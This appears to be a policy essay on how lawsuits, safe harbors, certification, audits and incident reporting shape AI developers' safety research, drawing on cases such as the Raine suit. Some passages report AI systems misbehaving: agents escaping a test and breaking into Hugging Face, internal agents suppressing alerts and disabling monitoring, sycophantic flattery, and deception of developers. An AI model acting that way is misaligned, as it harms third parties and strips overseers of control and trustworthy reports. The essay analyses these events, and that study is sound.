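Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. They asked the court to require age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI said the same day that it was planning parental controls, and within a month it announced a system for estimating users' ages. It thus adopted versions of two of the three measures, none of which is research. Plaintiffs tend to ask for features that a judge can order and check, and companies have an obvious reason to start with those.

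OpenAI also did research that the family hadn't asked for. In October 2025 it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians to define how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, where a user leans on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to the standard tests for future models.

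These scores should be read with some caution, because OpenAI designed the tests and trained the model to do well on the same kinds of conversation. Clinicians who judged the answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so a score of 97% measures agreement with OpenAI's own guidelines more than it measures safety. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. The company volunteered this unflattering estimate two months after the Raines sued, which strongly suggests that it cared about more than its lawsuits.

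OpenAI's interest in emotional reliance predates the Raine suit. The company named it as a risk in the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, before Garcia sued Character.AI, and published the studies with MIT seven months later. Its work on mental health emergencies also predates the suit. GPT-5 came out earlier in August 2025, and the Daily Journal reports OpenAI's claim that it gave poor responses in such emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. After the suit, OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard test for new models. The suit may have prompted that change, which is roughly what one would expect if courts reward visible precautions.

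The other two measures were smaller. OpenAI appointed eight specialists to an expert council, but the council only advises. In December 2025, the company also announced $2 million in grants for outside researchers studying AI and mental health. These grants are more valuable than their size suggests, at least if the researchers can publish freely, because outsiders can study questions the company would rather avoid. But the amount is tiny for a company whose revenue that year was roughly $13 billion.

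### Testing as evidence for both sides

OpenAI answered the Raine suit on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and blamed his misuse of the product. It also defended the launch of GPT-4o by saying the model had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Citing such testing supports a claim of reasonable care, but it would help less if the court judged the product rather than the company's conduct.

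The plaintiffs use the same testing to argue the opposite. The Raines allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible." In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another mother alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team to cut the testing to a week. Her lawyers quote an employee who said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch," and a warning from OpenAI's own safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

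Both sides could be right, because a model can pass every test it is given and still fail in situations the tests don't cover. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones, as Semafor reported. If a model had a 0.1% chance of responding dangerously to each message from a suicidal user, it would do very well on a test made up of single messages. But over 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one dangerous response would be about 63%, even if its safeguards didn't weaken.

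A plaintiff's lawyer can now ask whether a developer tested long conversations, which gives developers a good reason to test them. OpenAI included long conversations in the tests it reported in October 2025. This is probably the clearest case of a lawsuit encouraging better research, because the plaintiffs' account of what went wrong included a specific, fixable gap in the company's tests.

Other defenses are stronger when the developer knows less. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Research on detecting violent plans in conversations might prevent such attacks, but it would also make this defense harder to use in later suits.

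State governments mostly make a different argument. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they weren't, but also of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. A developer can reduce its exposure to such accusations by testing more, but it's cheaper to promise less about safety.

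Safety measures can also become evidence in such cases. Florida's attorney general had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by responding "Not so" to material on OpenAI's page for parents.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The most important case for research on AI agents is California's lawsuit over the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in a two-and-a-half-day attack. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data, but Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

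*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights the community shares, rather than negligence. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public.

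California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents, the penalties would come to about $265,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each Californian who was misled, and there were a million of them, the penalties would come to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. A court order could require specific safeguards for tests, whereas damages would only give a developer a financial reason to adopt them.

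OpenAI had already changed its testing. In a report on August 26, it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company later listed further steps, including independent reports on the incident and a framework for identifying when agents act against their instructions. Bonta's office didn't announce its investigation until September, so neither the investigation nor the lawsuit caused the August changes. OpenAI may have expected to be sued, but it would have had to fix its test environments anyway to keep using them.

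OpenAI also kept publishing unfavorable safety findings. In early October, days after the state subpoenaed it, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both in the complaint. These publications are hard to reconcile with the simple theory that the threat of a lawsuit stops companies from investigating, though the subpoena may have made secrecy less useful.

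The case also adds a cost that earlier lawsuits didn't, because a developer now has to pay for stronger containment whenever it tests dangerous abilities. In the chatbot cases, a developer risks trouble by testing too little, but here the test itself did the damage. Iowa's October complaint against OpenAI also includes a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents. For the illustrative developer, the evaluation suite saves $14.2 million a year under negligence but only $3 million under strict liability. If containment added $4 million to the cost, the suite would still save money under negligence but lose money under strict liability.

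### What else was pushing developers

In the autumn of 2025, the companies were under pressure from more than lawsuits. Grieving parents testified in the Senate, newspapers covered each new death, and the FTC demanded information on how companies tested their chatbots. A new California law required companion chatbot companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. Character.AI banned minors within weeks of these events, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed to that decision. Separating the causes is also somewhat artificial, because the lawsuits produced some of the press coverage and political pressure.

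Commercial pressure from customers sometimes opposed the legal pressure on developers, as it did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were distraught, and Ramakrishnan quotes one who said the change felt "like a personal loss." OpenAI brought the old model back within days. About two weeks later, the Raines sued over that model.

No family had sued Anthropic over a user's death when it published a study in June 2025 of how people used its chatbot for emotional support, or when it published test results in December on conversations about suicide and self-harm, including long ones. This suggests that OpenAI might have developed similar tests without the Raine suit. But the comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic's lawyers could read the complaints against OpenAI and anticipate similar suits.

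In two cases in 2025, public embarrassment led AI developers to make changes quickly without a lawsuit over the chatbot's behavior. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that they complained and mocked it online. The company withdrew the update within days and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. In August, Meta changed how its chatbots talk to teenagers after Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children.

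By early 2025, copyright owners had filed nearly 30 lawsuits against AI developers, but Strauss and colleagues found only about two company papers on copyright. They found 24 on accuracy, including false answers and coding errors. These problems had led to fewer lawsuits, but they annoy paying customers every day. If lawsuits were the main influence on published research, one would expect more papers on copyright than on accuracy.

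Copyright is an awkward test, however, because a developer can solve much of the problem by buying licenses and has good reason not to publish studies of what its models copied. Some other harms are awkward tests too. Women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual images of them that its chatbot Grok generated, and a judge has refused to pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The obvious response is to block such images, which takes a product decision and some engineering but little new science.

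### Research that grew without a lawsuit

Several kinds of safety research grew before anyone had sued over the harms they address. By 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and both later expanded this work. Research on deception and sabotage by AI agents was also well under way before the Hugging Face break-in. By 2025, for instance, researchers at several companies were studying how to catch misbehaving models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering.

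Model organisms are a particularly good example because Delaney and Guest had identified them as a neglected area. Anthropic has since published several such studies, including one in which teams of researchers tried to find a model's hidden goal. Nobody had sued over a hidden goal, and the results did not reflect well on the technology Anthropic sells.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also built large interpretability research programs without being sued for failing to understand their models. Some of this work makes test results easier to trust, but much of it reflects what the companies' founders and researchers believe about the dangers of AI, and it helps them recruit people who share those beliefs. Because lawsuits have so far had little to do with this research, a company whose leaders lost interest in it would face little legal pressure to continue.

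## Rules that reward chosen kinds of research

Ordinary liability makes developers pay for harm they cause and lets them decide how to prevent it. A legislature can also attach legal consequences to the research itself. It can protect a company that has run certain tests, charge more to one that hasn't, keep incident reports out of court, or require the work. Each of these rules requires lawmakers to define good research, and developers then have a reason to do what the definition describes, even if it describes the wrong research. Compulsory insurance and the EU's presumptions can also reward particular tests, but there the insurer or the court decides which tests count.

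### The problem of paying for measurable work

In "Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the main danger of such rules. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for their students' test scores, teachers have a reason to spend less time on creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A fixed salary can therefore be better than a bonus, even though the bonus would get more of the measured work done.

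Suppose another unit of measured work is worth b₁ to society and another unit of unmeasured work is worth b₂. People do some unmeasured work without any reward, but each extra unit of measured work displaces d units of it. If workers don't mind uncertain pay, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

b₁ − d·b₂

The illustrative developer's evaluation suite prevents $8 million of harm a year. Its interpretability project prevents $16 million but is much harder to measure. If each extra evaluation project displaces half an interpretability project, the best reward for evaluations is zero.

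The displacement could be smaller than that, because a developer can hire more people. It could even be negative, because evaluations turn up strange failures for interpretability researchers to explain, so more evaluation work may make interpretability research more productive. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at AI companies.

Car makers provide a real example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing cars by crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger's side. The original test had probably made drivers safer, but most of these manufacturers had done less to protect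 front passengers.

### What Ohio offered companies that hackers attack

A safe harbor limits or removes liability for a company that meets stated conditions. Ohio has had one for cybersecurity since November 2018. If hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue, a company can defend itself by proving that it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version, so the law doesn't tie them to any particular technique.

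Several states later passed similar laws, but there is very little evidence that Ohio's changed what companies do. No study seems to have compared security spending or breaches in Ohio with those elsewhere, before and after 2018. Such a study would be difficult, because a company with customers across the country still faces lawsuits in states without a safe harbor.

A study of medical malpractice suggests that safe harbors may matter less in court than their supporters expect. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that protecting doctors who followed accepted guidelines would have changed the outcome of only about 1% of the claims. The study couldn't show whether doctors would have followed guidelines more often to get the protection.

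### Protection in return for publication

The main U.S. federal proposal for AI is a bill called the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would make a developer immune from lawsuits over its AI's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing its evaluations and safeguards, along with a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's behavior. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures.

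The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill, denies that it creates blanket immunity, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). As of June 2026 the bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

Good model cards would let doctors compare systems. This could solve part of the problem in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where doctors won't pay extra for accuracy they can't see. The immunity would also make bad results less dangerous to the developer in court.

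But the results don't have to be good. A model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which is a low standard if their cards are thin. A developer that discovers a new and material failure has 30 days to disclose it, and can lose its immunity if someone is hurt because it didn't. The bill doesn't require developers to look for such failures or fix them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would protect developers from claims over much larger harms: certain disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a summary of its test results. OpenAI supported the bill, according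 to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). As of April 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was a February referral to a committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

A developer could meet these conditions without doing much research. The protocol needs only a high-level summary of the testing, and the developer can redact proprietary information. The RISE Act, by contrast, allows redactions from the model specification only for trade secrets unrelated to safety. The protocol must cover "whether and how" the developer uses outside evaluators, so a company could apparently comply by stating that it uses none. The developer also doesn't need new documents if it can't reasonably foresee that a model is materially different from one it has already evaluated, which is easier to claim if it hasn't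 looked closely at the new model.

A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by letting a federal agency test its models, and the agency could publish what it learned about released models. That would probably lead to better evaluations than having the developer write a summary about itself.

The shield could make a judgment-proof company even less careful. Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm would spend $10 million on a basic safety program that halves that chance. If publishing a protocol protected it from all claims, it would save money by dropping the program, and expected harm would rise by $2 billion. The exception for recklessness would prevent some of this, since a jury might well call a company reckless for doing nothing.

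### Protection in return for certification

An outside certifier could check the quality of a developer's safety work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that has promoted laws of this kind.

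The protection doesn't cover malfunctions, so a certified developer whose agent deleted someone's files could still have to pay, and would keep its legal reason to study such failures. For misuse, the research developers funded would depend on the certifier's requirements instead of the threat of lawsuits. Ball wants a system that encourages alignment research as well as monitoring and disclosure. Ball also points out that antitrust law might stop rivals from sharing safety research directly, but a private body could pass it between them.

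California considered a broader defense in SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom. The bill originally gave developers a defense against any claim for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the AI system, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), warned that this would lead to "check-the-box" safety, with certifiers lowering their standards to compete for customers. It also warned that companies using a certified system would have a reason not to examine its dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused harm on purpose.

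The bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The change affects the incentive to fund research that no certifier requires, such as the illustrative developer's interpretability project. If certification gave the developer complete immunity, the project would save it no money. With a presumption, the project would pay for itself if the developer still expected to lose more than about 31% of its cases.

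By July 2026 lawmakers had removed the protection. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version that would have created a state commission to write voluntary standards, some for minimum compliance with the law and some for more advanced safety. In August lawmakers removed the commission too and made clear that no developer had to hire a verifier. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed these changes.

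Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the law sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and a companion law requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029. A developer can presumably still show a jury its certificate as evidence of care. Trial lawyers who opposed the original bill had argued that being able to do this was enough for companies.

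Other states may revive the original bargain. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom expected two more states to introduce similar bills soon. Under a bill in the Ohio General Assembly, the attorney general would license verification organizations.

### Penalties for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan considers the opposite approach, penalizing developers that don't look for incidents and risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit to a victim would owe extra damages if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. It could also owe extra if it hadn't regularly employed competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a company that hadn't hired such outsiders could be personally liable.

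The extra damages would have to be large when harm is hard to trace. In the earlier example of a product with a possible hidden hazard, the company expected to pay $5 million if it tested but only $3 million if it didn't, because victims could prove causation only half the time. Raising damages for untested products by more than two-thirds would persuade it to test. But if victims could prove causation only one time in ten, damages would have to be more than eight times the loss. This approach works worst for slow, obscure harms, unless lawmakers combine it with something like Wagner's presumption of causation.

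A company that would go bankrupt anyway has no reason to fear extra damages, but its directors would still fear losing their own savings if they were personally liable. Companies usually promise to cover directors' legal costs and buy insurance for them, so lawmakers would have to limit these arrangements for personal liability to deter them.

A developer could also hire outsiders and give them too little time, or ask them only easy questions. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing organizations. Some of these founders may still own shares in those developers, and the organizations depend on developers for access to models. A jury would have to decide, perhaps years later, whether such an evaluator had been independent.

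These penalties would mostly support evaluations and incident study. Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals could do more for interpretability. It would penalize a developer that caused a catastrophe after failing to use a concrete precaution that a comparable rival used, if the precaution might plausibly have prevented it. Courts now look mainly at what most of an industry does, so this rule would let one careful company raise the standard. If a developer found a reliable way to detect deception inside a model, its rivals would have to adopt something similar or take a large legal risk. The rule would spread finished tools, but it wouldn't reward the company that paid to invent them. It might also lead rivals to discourage one another from being the first to adopt a new precaution.

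Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully offset the reasons liability gives developers not to look.

### Reports that plaintiffs can't use

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

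The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous incidents to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

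NASA has collected more than two million reports and issued thousands of safety alerts. Flying became much safer over the same period, but it is hard to say how many accidents this work prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

American hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organization, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain that analysis, though they can still get the patient's medical records. In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organizations. Most of those hospitals thought the feedback had helped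 them prevent further mistakes, which is encouraging, but they had chosen to take part. The national database meant to combine the lessons from different hospitals didn't publish its first results until more than a decade after the law passed.

These protections also hide findings from plaintiffs, as legal privilege does when a lawyer directs a breach investigation. But a company can lose privilege by sharing its lawyers' findings with outsiders, whereas a pilot or hospital gets protection by sharing. The incentives to put findings in writing also differ. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told breach investigators not to produce a written report, while a reporting system depends on written reports.

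A safety privilege could give the illustrative developer a reason to fund the interpretability project it abandoned. The developer dropped the project because its records would let victims prove causation 70% of the time instead of 50%. If the records stayed confidential, the project's total cost would fall from $21.8 million to $17 million, below the $20 million cost of doing nothing. Each victim would be less likely to win than if the records were available, but victims' uncompensated losses would fall from $20 million a year to $12 million because there would be fewer accidents.

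A developer might abuse the privilege by sending ordinary records through the protected channel. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a hospital use the federal law to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. An AI law could similarly protect the analysis of an incident but leave chat logs and launch decisions open to plaintiffs. Test results are harder to classify because they may be a victim's best evidence, but a nervous developer will avoid running tests if plaintiffs can get the results.

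### State duties to plan, report and submit to audits

Lawmakers can also require safety work directly. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

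*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's new act as the first to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings.

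The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and a framework is easier to follow if it commits the developer to little. The framework must explain how the developer handles ten subjects, including dangerous abilities and models that get around oversight while the developer uses them internally. But the developer chooses its own methods and can satisfy the law without funding any interpretability research.

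The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. This is strong evidence that audits can change conduct, and that Illinois may get less from them by letting developers pick the auditor.

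Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines wouldn't by themselves persuade the illustrative developer to buy a $5 million evaluation suite. But the act leaves existing liability in place. Injured people can't sue under the act directly, though they may be able to cite a violation as evidence of carelessness in a negligence case, where far more money is at stake.

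A developer in Illinois must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Interpretability research might help the developer recognize such a case, but a developer that can't recognize one doesn't have to report it. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't give the developer's own records the kind of protection hospitals have, so plaintiffs could probably still demand those records in discovery.

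### Whether it is too early to require anything

Ramakrishnan argues that duties to investigate must accompany liability, because society relies on developers to discover the dangers of their own systems. Liability can discourage that work, and it may even make a developer in trouble more reckless. A company awaiting a ruinous verdict has little to lose, so it might rush out a more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

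Shavell made a more general case for combining liability with regulation in "A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation" (1984). A regulator that can't tell how dangerous each company is will set a minimum standard too low for the most dangerous ones. Liability gives those companies a reason to do more, while the minimum standard restrains companies that expect to escape lawsuits or can't pay damages.

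Opponents reply that nobody yet knows what to require. In a letter about the auditor registry, California business groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent," with no settled procedures and too few people able to do the work. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also warns lawmakers against creating expectations too early. Ball points out that legal definitions of a frontier model become outdated quickly. Many missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training of an existing model. Illinois's definition counts the computing power used in that later training, but it may miss other methods developers find for improving models.

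Some people who once shared this concern have changed their minds. In 2024 Anthropic wanted companies and governments to develop outside testing through trial and error before settling standards. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests and for the power to block unsafe models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts. Ramakrishnan suggested in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature, but now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

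The worry about freezing immature methods is most serious for rules that name a particular test, because developers would put money into passing it even after researchers had found something better. A duty to investigate a particular danger by any credible method carries less of this risk, but it lets a developer choose an easy method. The Illinois act is closer to this kind of duty. The July version of SB 813 would have had experts review the standards every year to avoid both problems, but that part of the bill was dropped.

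The table compares what each design would probably lead a developer to fund. "Evidence" marks entries with some support from another industry, and "theory" marks those that rest on economic reasoning or the wording of the law. Nobody has measured any of these effects at AI developers.

| Design | Evaluations | Interpretability | Shielding documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for publishing plans and results (RISE Act, SB 3444) | Somewhat more, often easy ones (theory) | Almost none (theory) | Much more (theory) |
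| Protection for certification (Ball, early SB 813) | More of whatever the certifier tests (evidence: car crash tests) | Only if the certifier asks for it (theory) | More if developers can choose a lenient certifier (evidence: Gujarat audits) |
| Extra damages or personal liability for not investigating | More, especially by outsiders (theory) | Little, unless a rival already uses a working tool (theory) | Some, to prove that an investigation took place (theory) |
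| Protected reporting | More study of incidents (evidence: aviation and hospitals) | More if the law protects research records (theory) | Less need for it, but a reason to relabel ordinary records (theory) |
| Published frameworks (SB 53, RAISE Act) | More routine testing (theory) | Little (theory) | More, because developers write their own promises (theory) |
| Annual independent audits (Illinois) | More, if the framework promises them (theory) | Little (theory) | Less if the auditor is truly independent (evidence: Gujarat audits) |
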